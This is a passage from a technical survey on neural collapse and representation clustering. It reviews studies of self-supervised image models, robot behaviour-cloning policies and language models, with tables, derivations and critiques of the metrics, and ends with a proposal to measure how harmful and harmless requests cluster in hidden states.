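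The network's clustering by image stopped improving early in training, while its clustering by class improved until the end. The invariance term also changed little during training, and most of the later fall in the loss came from the regularization term. When Ben-Shaul and colleagues cut the weight of the variance penalty to a fifth of its usual value, probe accuracy for the classes clearly dropped. When they raised the weight to four times its usual value, accuracy stayed about the same, even though copies of the same image were farther apart. Spreading images out therefore seems to matter more for the classes than pulling copies together. Ben-Shaul and colleagues do not explain how spreading images out would sort them by class.

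The same trend appeared with three other self-supervised methods and on several other datasets, including ImageNet, but the degree of clustering varied. In small vision transformers trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, NCC accuracy on the training images was at most about 20%.

### Why probe accuracy cannot replace NCC accuracy

Ben-Shaul and colleagues also divided NCC accuracy by the accuracy of a linear probe. For the object classes, this ratio rose to about 0.75, meaning NCC accuracy was about three quarters of probe accuracy. The 0.75 must be the raw ratio, which the appendix plots, because the main plot divides each ratio by its value before training, so its curves start at 1 and 0.75 would be a decline. For copies of individual images, the ratio had already reached 0.9 by epoch 100.

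This undermines Taş and Wagner's later justification for their probes, which was that probe accuracy and NCC accuracy agree. They agree in many networks trained with labels, when the categories are the training labels. But Taş and Wagner applied probes to categories that their models were never trained on, where a probe can score much higher than NCC.

More recent figures show how much the gap varies. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained the same architecture with and without labels on four datasets and measured the accuracy of each version on test images. The table gives both accuracies and their ratio.

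| Dataset | No labels: NCC | No labels: probe | Ratio | Labels: NCC | Labels: probe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 90.2% | 0.98 | 93.0% | 93.4% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6% | 65.7% | 0.83 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.99 |
| mini-ImageNet | 60.8% | 65.3% | 0.93 | 75.2% | 74.0% | 1.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.6% | 44.6% | 0.91 | 48.3% | 52.6% | 0.92 |

For models trained without labels, probe accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than NCC accuracy. For models trained with labels, the two were nearly equal on three datasets but 4 points apart on the fourth. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for NCC accuracy, which also takes less compute because it requires only the class means.

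### Object classes compared with arbitrary groupings

A probe can read many different groupings from the same hidden states, so a good score for object classes does not show that the network favours them. To test whether it does, Ben-Shaul and colleagues created groupings that ranged from arbitrary to meaningful. They trained a second network, a ResNet-18, with labels and saved its predictions at several points in training. These predictions sort the images in a fixed but arbitrary way before training and match the object classes by the end. The researchers then trained probes to predict each grouping from the self-supervised network's hidden states.

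As self-supervised training went on, probe accuracy rose for groupings close to the object classes and hardly changed for the most arbitrary ones. Deeper layers did better on every grouping, and their advantage was largest for those close to the object classes. This is good evidence that training favours object classes. The arbitrary groupings make a more demanding comparison than labels assigned at random, because even an untrained network computes its predictions from the pixels and may give similar-looking images the same label.

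The architecture of the network that produces the groupings also matters. In a second version of the test, that network was a vision transformer, and at every stage before the end of its training, the probes predicted its groupings less accurately than the ResNet-18's. The self-supervised network is convolutional, like the ResNet-18, so its hidden states are apparently better suited to predicting groupings that a convolutional network would make.

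Ben-Shaul and colleagues ran the same comparison with the CDNV, dividing its value for object classes by its value for arbitrary groupings. This ratio fell during training, entirely because the distance between class means grew. The corresponding ratio for the variance within classes stayed roughly constant, so the classes did not become tighter. In the original description of neural collapse, by contrast, the examples close in on their class mean.

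This pattern is expected when most of the variance lies within classes. If the within-class share of the variance falls from 95% to 90%, a relative drop of only about 5%, the between-class share doubles from 5% to 10%. The ratio of the two falls from 19 to 9, and the CDNV falls with it. A CDNV can therefore halve while the classes remain almost as wide. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti found that the directional CDNV falls much further.

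Probe accuracy also rose during training for the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. Superclass accuracy rose relative to class accuracy in deeper layers, and accuracy on the 100 classes peaked before the last layer. This suggests that later layers favour broader categories. However, a probe that can read the individual classes can often read groups of them too, even arbitrary ones. Random groups of five classes would be a useful baseline.

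### Why training without labels can resemble training with them

Luthra, Yang and Galanti offer a partial explanation for contrastive learning, a kind of self-supervised training that pulls copies of one image together and pushes different images apart. For image i, the loss they study is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_i'))}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j))},$$

where $z_i$ is the network's output for the image and $z_i'$ its output for an altered copy. The sum runs over all other images and their copies. It includes images of the same class, so the loss pushes one cat away from another just as it pushes cats away from dogs.

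They compared this loss with a supervised version that leaves images of the same class out of the sum. The supervised version uses labels only to stop the loss from pushing members of a class apart. For C classes of equal size, they proved that

$$L_{\text{supervised}}\;\le\;L_{\text{label-free}}\;\le\;L_{\text{supervised}}+\log\!\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right).$$

The proof uses the fact that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so every term in the sum lies between 1/e and e. With N images and n per class, the terms from the same class add up to at most ne, and the others to at least (N−n)/e. Removing the same-class terms therefore changes the sum by a factor of at most $1+ne^2/(N-n)$, which equals $1+e^2/(C-1)$ when the C classes are equal in size. The two losses differ by at most the natural logarithm of this factor, which is about 0.60 with 10 classes, 0.07 with 100 and 0.007 with 1,000.

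The theorem makes no assumptions about the architecture, the images or the way training alters them, and a more general form covers classes of unequal size. It assumes that the loss uses plain cosines, but contrastive methods often divide the cosines by a number called the temperature, $\tau$. This replaces $e^2$ in the bound with $e^{2/\tau}$. With 100 classes, the bound rises to 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5 and to about 15 at 0.1, where it guarantees almost nothing.

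To test the theorem, Luthra, Yang and Galanti trained networks with the label-free loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, mini-ImageNet and SVHN, and tracked both that loss and the supervised loss. The gap between the two stayed within the bound throughout. They also trained on five random subsets of the classes for each number of classes. The gap shrank as the number of classes grew, as predicted, though it widened slightly during training. A second network trained directly on the supervised loss reached only a slightly lower value of that loss than the label-free network did.

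They also proved that the supervised loss is lowest when the hidden states collapse to one point per class and the points form a simplex. This proof treats the hidden states as free variables and assumes classes of equal size and at least C−1 dimensions. Together, the two theorems do not imply that training without labels leads toward neural collapse. The bound holds for any way of sorting the images into groups of equal size, including a random one, and hidden states cannot collapse toward all of these groupings at once.

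The difference in loss between collapsed and uncollapsed hidden states is also very small. If 100 equal classes have fully collapsed to a simplex, images from different classes have a cosine of −1/99. If every image instead has its own point and all these points form one large simplex, which requires many dimensions, the cosine between any two images is almost zero and there are no class clusters. Copies of the same image coincide in both cases, so the supervised losses differ only by the difference in cosine, about 0.01. The theorem allows a gap of 0.07. A network can therefore come very close to the lowest supervised loss without grouping images by class. The label-free loss is even lower, by about 0.007, for the arrangement without classes.

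The preference for object classes must therefore come partly from something other than the loss value. A likely source is the network, which cannot give an image just any hidden state and tends to give similar images similar ones. The experiments with arbitrary groupings support this, because the architecture affected their results.

Luthra, Yang and Galanti acknowledge that similar losses need not produce similar hidden states, and their CIFAR-100 results show this. With class means computed from 100 labelled examples per class, NCC accuracy on test images was 57.3% after label-free training and 70.8% after training on the supervised loss.

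In the follow-up, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti directly compared the hidden states of networks trained with different losses from the same initial weights, on the same batches and the same altered images. Their main measure, centered kernel alignment, compares how similar each pair of images is in one network with how similar the same pair is in the other, and is 1 when the two patterns of similarity match exactly. On Tiny ImageNet, after 1,000 epochs, the score was 0.87 between the network trained with the label-free loss and the one trained with its supervised version. It was 0.043 between the label-free network and one trained with a different supervised loss, which pulls all images of a class together.

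The first score rose with the number of classes and with the temperature, as the paper's theory predicted, but fell when training continued much longer. The theory guarantees little after the first few epochs of large-scale training.

Label-free training therefore resembles a mild form of supervision that merely stops pushing members of a class apart. On Tiny ImageNet, this mild supervision hardly improved clustering, with an NCC accuracy on test images of 40.8%, compared with 40.6% without labels and 48.6% with the loss that pulls members of a class together.

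### Robot policies and the position of an object

A robot policy is a network that turns observations, such as camera images, into movements. In behaviour cloning, researchers train it to reproduce an expert's movements. In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024, ICLR 2025), Qi, Yin and Yang studied policies in which a vision encoder turns recent images into a hidden state and an action decoder turns that state into movements. They measured collapse in the hidden state.

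The first task was Lunar Lander, a simple video game with four possible actions. The hidden states clustered strongly by action, but the actions were the training labels, so this was ordinary neural collapse. The other two tasks used continuous movements and had no training categories. In one, the robot was trained on 500 demonstrations to push a T-shaped block across a surface to a target position, and in the other it was trained on 1,000 demonstrations to stack one block on another.

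Qi and colleagues based their categories on the target's pose relative to the object, given by the horizontal and vertical offsets and the rotation needed to line the two up. The signs of these three numbers define eight classes, such as "move the block southwest and turn it counter-clockwise". In an alternative scheme, they used the signs of the object's actual movement during the expert's next actions.

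Qi and colleagues tracked three measures: the CDNV, the relative variation in the lengths of the centred class means, and the standard deviation of the cosines between those means. All three fell during training in both tasks, and for pushing they fell with two encoders and two decoders. The results are plotted as curves computed on the training samples, so they do not show how well the clustering carries over to new images.

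For pushing, the CDNV was much lower for classes based on the target's pose than for classes based on the object's next movement. When Qi and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the expert's actions into five groups, the CDNV for these groups kept rising during training. The hidden states therefore seem to represent the block's destination better than the robot's next action.

A falling CDNV does not prove that the hidden states form eight clusters, however. Suppose a network encodes the three numbers along three perpendicular axes, with examples spread evenly from −1 to 1 on each. Each class then fills a cube with sides of length 1 and has a variance of 3/12 = 0.25. The squared distance between two class means is 1, 2 or 3, depending on how many signs differ, so the average CDNV is

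$$\frac{1}{7}\left(3\cdot\frac{0.25}{1}+3\cdot\frac{0.25}{2}+\frac{0.25}{3}\right)\approx 0.17.$$

The centred class means all have the same length, and their cosines have a standard deviation of 0.47. A policy that just learns to encode the pose would therefore move toward these values without gaps between the classes.

A further test by Qi and colleagues fits this explanation. They divided each of the three numbers into four or six bins, giving 64 or 216 classes, and still found clustering, though it was weaker and the CDNV sometimes rose after initially falling. If the hidden states had collapsed completely onto eight points, many of the finer classes would have shared a point and been indistinguishable. The network therefore retained information about the pose within each of the eight classes.

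Clustering by pose also did not guarantee a good policy. In the pushing task, the score is the share of the target area that the block covers at the end. The best policy scored around 70%. Policies with an LSTM, an older decoder, scored far lower, yet their visual hidden states showed similar clustering.

Results on the same task suggest that learning one kind of category helps little with another. The policy scored 30.2% with an encoder that had been trained to recognise objects in ImageNet and then frozen, and 30.0% with a frozen encoder that had random weights. When Qi and colleagues trained the encoders together with the rest of the policy, the scores rose to 62.8% and 63.7%. They suggest that the hidden states regroup during this training, from object types to poses. As evidence, they trained one policy on five versions of the pushing task in turn. Each time, the collapse measures fell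 on the new version and rose or levelled off on the old one. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because the policy regrouped between versions of the same task, not from object types to poses.

### Training robots to cluster by pose

With only 100 demonstrations, clustering was weaker and the policies performed worse. Qi and colleagues therefore tried to produce the clustering directly. They trained the vision encoder for 50 epochs to minimize

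$$0.1\cdot\text{CDNV}+10\cdot(\text{variation in length}+\text{variation in angle}),$$

and then trained the whole policy for another 50 epochs. The baseline policy trained for 100 epochs without this first stage. The table gives the scores for pushing blocks in the shape of four letters, with 100 demonstrations for each policy.

| Encoder | First stage | R | O | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
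| ResNet | none | 20.2% | 42.3% | 38.5% | 24.1% |
| ResNet | classes from target pose | 36.0% | 72.0% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| ResNet | classes from next movement | 37.8% | 76.9% | 48.8% | 35.1% |
| DINOv2 | none | 19.0% | 37.5% | 24.6% | 19.4% |
| DINOv2 | pose-based clustering | 21.1% | 46.0% | 24.7% | 24.7% |

The gain was 10 to 35 percentage points with ResNet but at most 9 with DINOv2, and for the letter B it was practically zero.

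Qi and colleagues ran ten trials of each policy on a real robot arm in each of three settings. With 50 demonstrations, the baseline succeeded twice and the pretrained policy four times. With 100, they succeeded five and eight times, and with 200 demonstrations in a cluttered scene, six and nine times. Ten trials are too few to rule out chance in any single comparison, but the pretrained policy did better in all three.

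These gains may not come from the clustering. The first stage requires the true pose of the block in every training image, which the researchers obtained on the real robot by attaching a printed marker to the block. The baseline never received these poses during training. A fairer baseline would use them with an ordinary loss, for example by training the encoder to predict the class or the three numbers.

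In their navigation study, where the classes are directions to the goal, Son and colleagues included a baseline that first trained the encoder to classify the direction with cross-entropy. On the route with several intersections, the robot completed 16% of trips with this baseline, 48% without a first stage, and 74% with line training. Direction labels alone therefore do not explain the gain from line training.

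Their results are less favourable to the simplex that Qi and colleagues used. An adapted version of that method did worse than skipping the first stage on three of four simulated routes, and only one percentage point better on the fourth. The task and classes were different, so this is not a direct replication. The timing of the extra training also matters. When Son and colleagues applied their own clustering loss at the same time as the policy loss, the robot never reached the goal, even on an easy route where the ordinary policy succeeded in 88% of trips.

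Their real-world tests were small. The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 indoor trials with line training and 4 of 10 without it. On a campus it succeeded in 7 of 10 trials with line training and 6 of 10 without it, and in open terrain in 2 of 6 and 1 of 6, respectively.

Son and colleagues also used held-out images to test a policy that had never been given direction classes. They chose an axis to match the expected order of the five directions. The peaks appeared in that order along the axis, but the classes overlapped heavily. The peaks for "far" and "near" directions on the same side were less than 0.06 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 after line training. Because of how the axis was chosen, the correct order is weak evidence that the policy had organised its hidden states by direction.

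Other robot models start from large networks trained on images and text, which may group scenes by quite different features. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examines such a network on simulated episodes in which a robot opens a microwave or cabinet door in different kitchens. The hidden states clustered mainly by what stood in front of the robot, such as a tabletop, a stove or an oven, although these objects had little to do with the task. Hidden states from the same stage of the task did not align across kitchens. After training with an added loss that ties the hidden states to the robot's own state, episodes at similar stages lay closer together, even when the kitchens looked different. In a single kitchen, the original hidden states might well have appeared organised by stage, so a test of such categories needs examples from several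 scenes.

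## Applying the measure to language models

A language model is also a classifier. It takes a stretch of text, the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The model represents the context as a hidden state $h$ in its last layer and gives each token $c$ the score $\langle w_c, h\rangle$, where $w_c$ is the token's weight vector. The class of a context is the token that follows it, so the class mean for "dog" is the average hidden state of all contexts followed by "dog".

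### Four broken conditions

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which neural collapse normally occurs, none of which language modelling meets: few classes, classes of equal size, unambiguous labels, and training that continues well past zero error.

The geometry of the simplex ETF limits the number of classes. Its C vectors span C−1 dimensions, so d-dimensional hidden states can fit at most d+1 classes. In a plane, for example, three vectors can point 120° apart, but four cannot all be at equal angles to each other. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1's has about 128,000, far more than the number of dimensions in their hidden states.

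Tokens also differ greatly in frequency. In the stories that Wu and Papyan used for training, a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

The same context can precede different tokens. More than half of the sequences in that dataset begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three quarters of these. The hidden state after "time" is the same in every case. If all examples of each token collapsed to one point, this hidden state would equal the class means of the comma and of every other token that follows the phrase. Those means would then coincide, so complete collapse onto separate points is impossible.

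Finally, developers usually pass through the training text only a few times, so the terminal phase of training never begins.

### Measuring collapse toward tokens

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on TinyStories, a set of 2.1 million children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models used 30 variants of the GPT-Neo architecture, with hidden states of 64 to 1,024 dimensions, 1 to 12 layers and 3.4 to 205 million parameters. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, but a simplex ETF can have at most 1,025 vectors even in the widest model.

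They therefore replaced or adapted the usual measures:

- For variability within classes, they used the CDNV but divided it once more by the squared distance between the class means, to give more weight to tokens that are easily confused.
- For the arrangement of class means, they measured hyperspherical uniformity, which is how evenly the means spread over a sphere. They scaled each centred mean to length 1, took the logarithm of the inverse distance between every pair, and computed how much these values vary.
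- For the alignment between weight vectors and class means, they computed the cosine for each token and also how much the cosines vary across tokens.
- For the nearest-class-center property, they counted how often the final layer and the nearest class mean pick the same token on validation text.

Larger and longer-trained models generally had lower within-class variability, better hyperspherical uniformity and better agreement with the nearest class mean. Variability fell more with width than with depth. The average alignment between weight vectors and class means showed no clear trend with size. Stronger weight decay increased collapse, as it does in image classifiers.

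The result for within-class variability is less certain than it looks, because the modified CDNV depends on the scale of the hidden states:

$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\,\|\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\|^4}.$$

Doubling every hidden state multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter even though the relative positions stay the same. Wu and Papyan report that the centred class means grew longer with width and training, which would lower the measure by itself. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, describes this problem in an earlier version of his own work, where the same formula showed a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest model in one family. The larger number of dimensions alone accounted for a factor of 64. With the standard CDNV, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. Abrahao measured groups of tokens, so his correction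 does not apply directly to single tokens. Agreement with the nearest class mean is better evidence that larger models collapse more, because rescaling does not affect it.

The result for angles has a different weakness. Wu and Papyan found that the cosines between class means varied more in larger models, and concluded that some pairs of tokens increasingly interfere with each other. But they measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the average, and the average cosine fell to about 0.001, so the ratio could rise even if the spread did not.

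### The relation to validation loss

Across the 230 models, those with more collapse generally had lower validation loss, the error in predicting tokens in new stories. Size and training could cause both, so Wu and Papyan also compared 21 two-layer, 768-dimensional models that differed only in the random order of the training data.

| Measure | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variability | 0.19 | 0.049 |
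| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.487 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Average alignment with weight vectors | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Variation in alignment | 0.00 | 0.978 |
| Agreement with nearest class mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

A p-value threshold of 0.05 is too lenient when testing seven measures. Dividing it by seven gives 0.007, and only hyperspherical uniformity, average alignment and agreement with the nearest mean meet that threshold. Within-class variability, the property that gives neural collapse its name, misses it. All 21 models are small and were trained for only one pass through the data. A correlation among them also cannot show that collapse causes better predictions.

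### Single tokens as a form of interpretability

Wu and Papyan suggest that the measures can help people interpret individual tokens, and give two examples from their most thoroughly trained model. The first uses 15 words with several meanings, such as "bat", "spring" and "bank". They expected the class means of these words to lie close to the global mean, because averaging over unrelated uses cancels out much of what is specific to each. For 13 of the words, the distance from the global mean was below the average of 106.9, and for "wave" it was only 43.5. "Date" and "match" were farther away than average, at 111.7 and 114.7.

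Wu and Papyan did not compare these words with single-meaning words of similar frequency. This matters because Abrahao found that frequent tokens tend to have shorter centred means in all 14 of his models.

The other example is a set of 38 English first names. All had a lower modified CDNV than the average token, although "Anna" and "Tim" came close. Wu and Papyan suggest that names are distinct from one another and occur in different contexts from other words. The value for "Jacob" was about 170 times lower than the average. A value that low could result from a token being very rare, since a token with only one example has no within-class variance.

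These values measure how well each name separates from other tokens, but not whether names form a group. "John" and "Mary" could both be easy to separate from all other tokens and still be no closer to each other than to "spoon".

### From tokens to named categories

"Dog" is a training label for a language model, but "animal" is a human-defined category that covers many tokens. Categories such as "emotion" and "harmful request" are even further from the training labels, because they usually describe a whole passage.

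Named categories avoid most of the problems with tokens. A researcher can choose a few categories, collect the same number of examples for each and leave out ambiguous ones. With so few classes, the limit of d+1 hardly matters. But as with image models trained without labels, the loss does not directly reward collapse toward the categories.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, explain how next-token training can still produce them. They start with a table that has a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives a matrix $\tilde S$, which singular value decomposition splits into separate directions ordered by importance:

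$$\tilde S = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W \propto U\Sigma^{1/2}R, \qquad H \propto R^\top\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top.$$

The rows of $W$ are the tokens' weight vectors, the columns of $H$ are the contexts' hidden states, and $R$ is a rotation. Under idealised assumptions, training approximately produces this arrangement. Tokens that can follow the same contexts get similar weight vectors.

A small example, modelled on one of theirs, shows the effect. Each context has the form "The organism that … is".

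| Context | dog | shark | rose | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| grows roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has fur | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| has fins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bears acorns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The most important direction separates animals from plants and has a singular value of √3. The other two separate dog from shark and rose from oak, each with a singular value of 1. Up to rotation and scale, the weight vectors are (0.66, 0.71, 0) for dog, (0.66, −0.71, 0) for shark, (−0.66, 0, 0.71) for rose and (−0.66, 0, −0.71) for oak. The within-class variance for animals and for plants is 0.5, and the squared distance between their means is 1.73, so the CDNV is 0.29. Four equally distant words would have a CDNV of 0.5, so the two animals are closer together than unrelated words would be, but they have not collapsed to one point. The directional CDNV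 is 0.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also proved that, for a squared-error loss, a direction with singular value σ takes time proportional to 1/σ to emerge. In the example, animals would separate from plants in 58% of the time it takes to separate dog from shark. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed a similar order in a two-layer transformer, which learned broad categories such as animals and plants by epoch 20 and finer ones between epochs 40 and 200.

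The theory treats hidden states as free variables and assumes they have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, but real language models have fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore also looked for categories in small datasets with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts, and in GPT-2. Single directions rarely had a clear meaning, but grouping tokens by their signs on the five to seven most important directions produced groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They judged each group from a picture of its 40 most typical members. These pictures show that some groups are recognisable, but not how tightly the groups cluster or how many would look meaningful by chance.

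### Categories as simplices

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) tested many more categories, but in the tokens' weight vectors rather than in hidden states. They used Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B and took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

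They first whitened the weight vectors, which removes correlations and makes the variance equal in all directions. For each category, they then looked for a vector on which all the category's words have the same projection and all other words have a projection of zero. If the fit were perfect, the category's words would have collapsed along this direction, though they could still differ in every other direction.

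Park and colleagues fitted each noun category's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where the fitted value should be 1, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the weight vectors among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that the words of a category share a direction.

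They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the vectors for categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a simplex. "Simplex" has a weaker meaning here than in neural collapse. For example, any three points that do not lie on a line form a simplex, whatever their distances and angles.

They also proved that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", because making animal words more likely should not change the balance between mammals and other animals. In Gemma, the cosines were close to zero, as predicted. On average, adding the vector from plant to animal raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The standard deviation of the reptile–mammal change was 1.2, so many individual pairs did shift. These changes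 follow directly from the inner products of the vectors, so they are not a separate test of the model's behaviour.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the analysis with categories that should not show this structure. Five categories made of random objects also formed simplices and had perpendicular vectors. Animal categories did too when the weight vectors were random and untrained. The vectors for joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

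They attribute these results to whitening and high dimension. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2B's hidden states, have a typical cosine of only 0.02. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, and that a category's vector is the average of its words. For a category of m words, this average has a squared length of 1/m. Its inner product with the average of any subset of those words is also 1/m, so

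$$\langle v_{\text{animal}},\, v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}\rangle = \frac1m-\frac1m = 0.$$

This holds for any list of words and any subset of it. The CDNV for two such categories of 50 words each would be (50−1)/2 = 24.5, so perfect perpendicularity can occur without any clustering.

One control by Park and colleagues partly answers this objection. They estimated the parent and child categories from separately drawn samples of 70% of their words. With this sampling, the calculation above gives a cosine of about −0.24 for perpendicular, unrelated word vectors when the child has half as many words as its parent. The cosines reached about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero for the original ones. The words in a real category must therefore share something that does not depend on the sample. No comparable control supports the simplices, and neither result measures how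 tightly the words cluster.

### How much variation belongs to categories

Abrahao measured hidden states directly in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He recorded hidden states from the second-to-last layer on Wikipedia text and split their variance into three parts: variation among contexts followed by the same token, variation among token means within a category, and variation among the category means. For the main results, a clustering algorithm sorted the token means into ten categories. The table shows six of the models.

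| Model | Within a token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories | CDNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 4.62 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 8.05 |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 9.91 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% | 2.55 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% | 5.08 |

GPT-2 XL is an exception because its category means lie almost on one line. In the other 13 models, 88–96% of the variance lies within categories, far above the 20% limit that Rangamani and colleagues set for a collapsed layer. The algorithm also chose its categories to be compact, so ten categories named by people would usually score worse.

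Untrained models had about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones. But when Abrahao ran the same algorithm on random points with the same covariance as the token means, the advantage over shuffled categories was 57–92% as large as with the real data, so most of the apparent clustering comes from the algorithm and the overall shape of the data. Abrahao also repeated the analysis with parts of speech, which do not depend on the hidden states, and found a similar division of the variance.

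Abrahao argues that the variation within categories is useful information and not a sign of unfinished training. Suppose a category contains only "he" and "she". If every context followed by either word had the same hidden state, the model would have to give the same odds for the two words every time. To let the context decide, the hidden states must differ. Let $\bar q$ be the average probability of "he" within the pair, $I$ the information that the context provides about the choice, and $R$ the largest allowed distance between the two words' weight vectors. Abrahao proved that the within-category variance $D$ satisfies

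$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

If the two words are equally common and the context always determines which one follows, $I$ is $\ln 2$ and the variance is at least $2.8/R^2$. In four models, Abrahao measured 286 pairs of tokens from the same category. The variance along the direction that separates the two tokens rose with the information (rank correlation 0.94), but its median was 21 times the theorem's minimum. The theorem therefore explains why some variance must remain, but not why there is so much. Abrahao has not proved the theorem for larger categories.

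For categories of many words, he compared this information with the spread of the token means. Across 25 broad WordNet categories, the rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.83 in the four models. Categories in which the choice of word depends more on context therefore tend to be more spread out.

The share of variance between categories also changes differently during training than it does in image classifiers. In the Pythia models, it rose from about 3% to 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6% in most sizes, and partly recovered in four of the six sizes measured. In OLMo-2-1B, the share between parts of speech peaked at 12.8%, fell to 5.0% and recovered to 8.4%. The models' predictions kept improving throughout, so a language model can become less collapsed toward categories without getting worse.

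### Current models and harmful requests

No published study appears to have applied the full set of measures to named categories in a recent large language model. Abrahao reports the CDNV and variance shares but not NCC accuracy or the directional CDNV. He notes that much larger models and models trained to follow instructions have not been measured. Park and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model, but only its weight vectors.

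Harmful requests would be a natural category to test. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) suggests that concepts relevant to safety have a richer geometry than a single direction, partly because of the simplices that Park and colleagues found. Those simplices are weak evidence, given the results with random categories. A direct test would record one hidden state for each request, such as the one at its last token, and compare harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. With only two categories, the angles would be uninformative, but the full and directional CDNV, NCC accuracy and probe accuracy could still be computed on held-out requests. Dividing harmful requests into several kinds, such as fraud, weapons and harassment, would also allow a test of whether their class means approach a simplex ETF.

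## Checking that a high score means something

Suppose a probe separates harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy on held-out examples. The language model may represent harmfulness, or the probe may only be detecting that the harmful requests are longer or share a few words it has memorised. Even if the model does represent harmfulness, it may never use that representation when it answers. Further tests can distinguish these cases. A more basic problem with collapse toward training labels is that it occurs even when the labels are random.

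### Collapse under arbitrary labels

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed the simplified model that treats the last hidden states as free variables. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, applied it to classifiers trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. For C classes of n examples each, training then minimizes

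$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c,i}\ell(Wh_{c,i}+b,\;c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\|h_{c,i}\|^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and the λs set the strength of the penalties. The formula contains hidden states and labels but no images. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the hidden states have at least C dimensions, every solution with the lowest loss has one point per class, and these points form a simplex ETF. A shortened argument, leaving out the offsets $b_c$, has three steps.

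1. Fix the weights $W$ and replace all hidden states in a class by their mean. Cross-entropy is convex in the hidden state, so its average cannot rise. The penalty on squared length falls unless the hidden states were already equal. The best solution therefore has a single point $h_c$ for each class.
2. Call the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class the lead, and let $m$ be the average lead over all pairs of classes. By convexity again, the average cross-entropy is at least $\log(1+(C-1)e^{-m})$, and it reaches this value only if all leads are equal. With $\bar w$ as the average weight vector, the average lead is

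$$m=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_c\langle w_c-\bar w,\;h_c\rangle.$$

3. For weights and hidden states of a given total size, $m$ is largest when $\bar w=0$ and each $h_c$ is the same positive multiple of $w_c$. Equal leads then require $\|w_c\|^2-\langle w_c,w_{c'}\rangle$ to be the same for every pair. Because the weight vectors sum to zero, this is possible only if they have equal length and every pair has a cosine of −1/(C−1).

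The labels only determine which hidden states belong together. Shuffling the labels among the images changes neither the lowest possible loss nor the geometry. Zhu and colleagues also proved that with more than C dimensions, every local minimum of this loss is a global minimum, so gradient descent should not get stuck at a worse solution.

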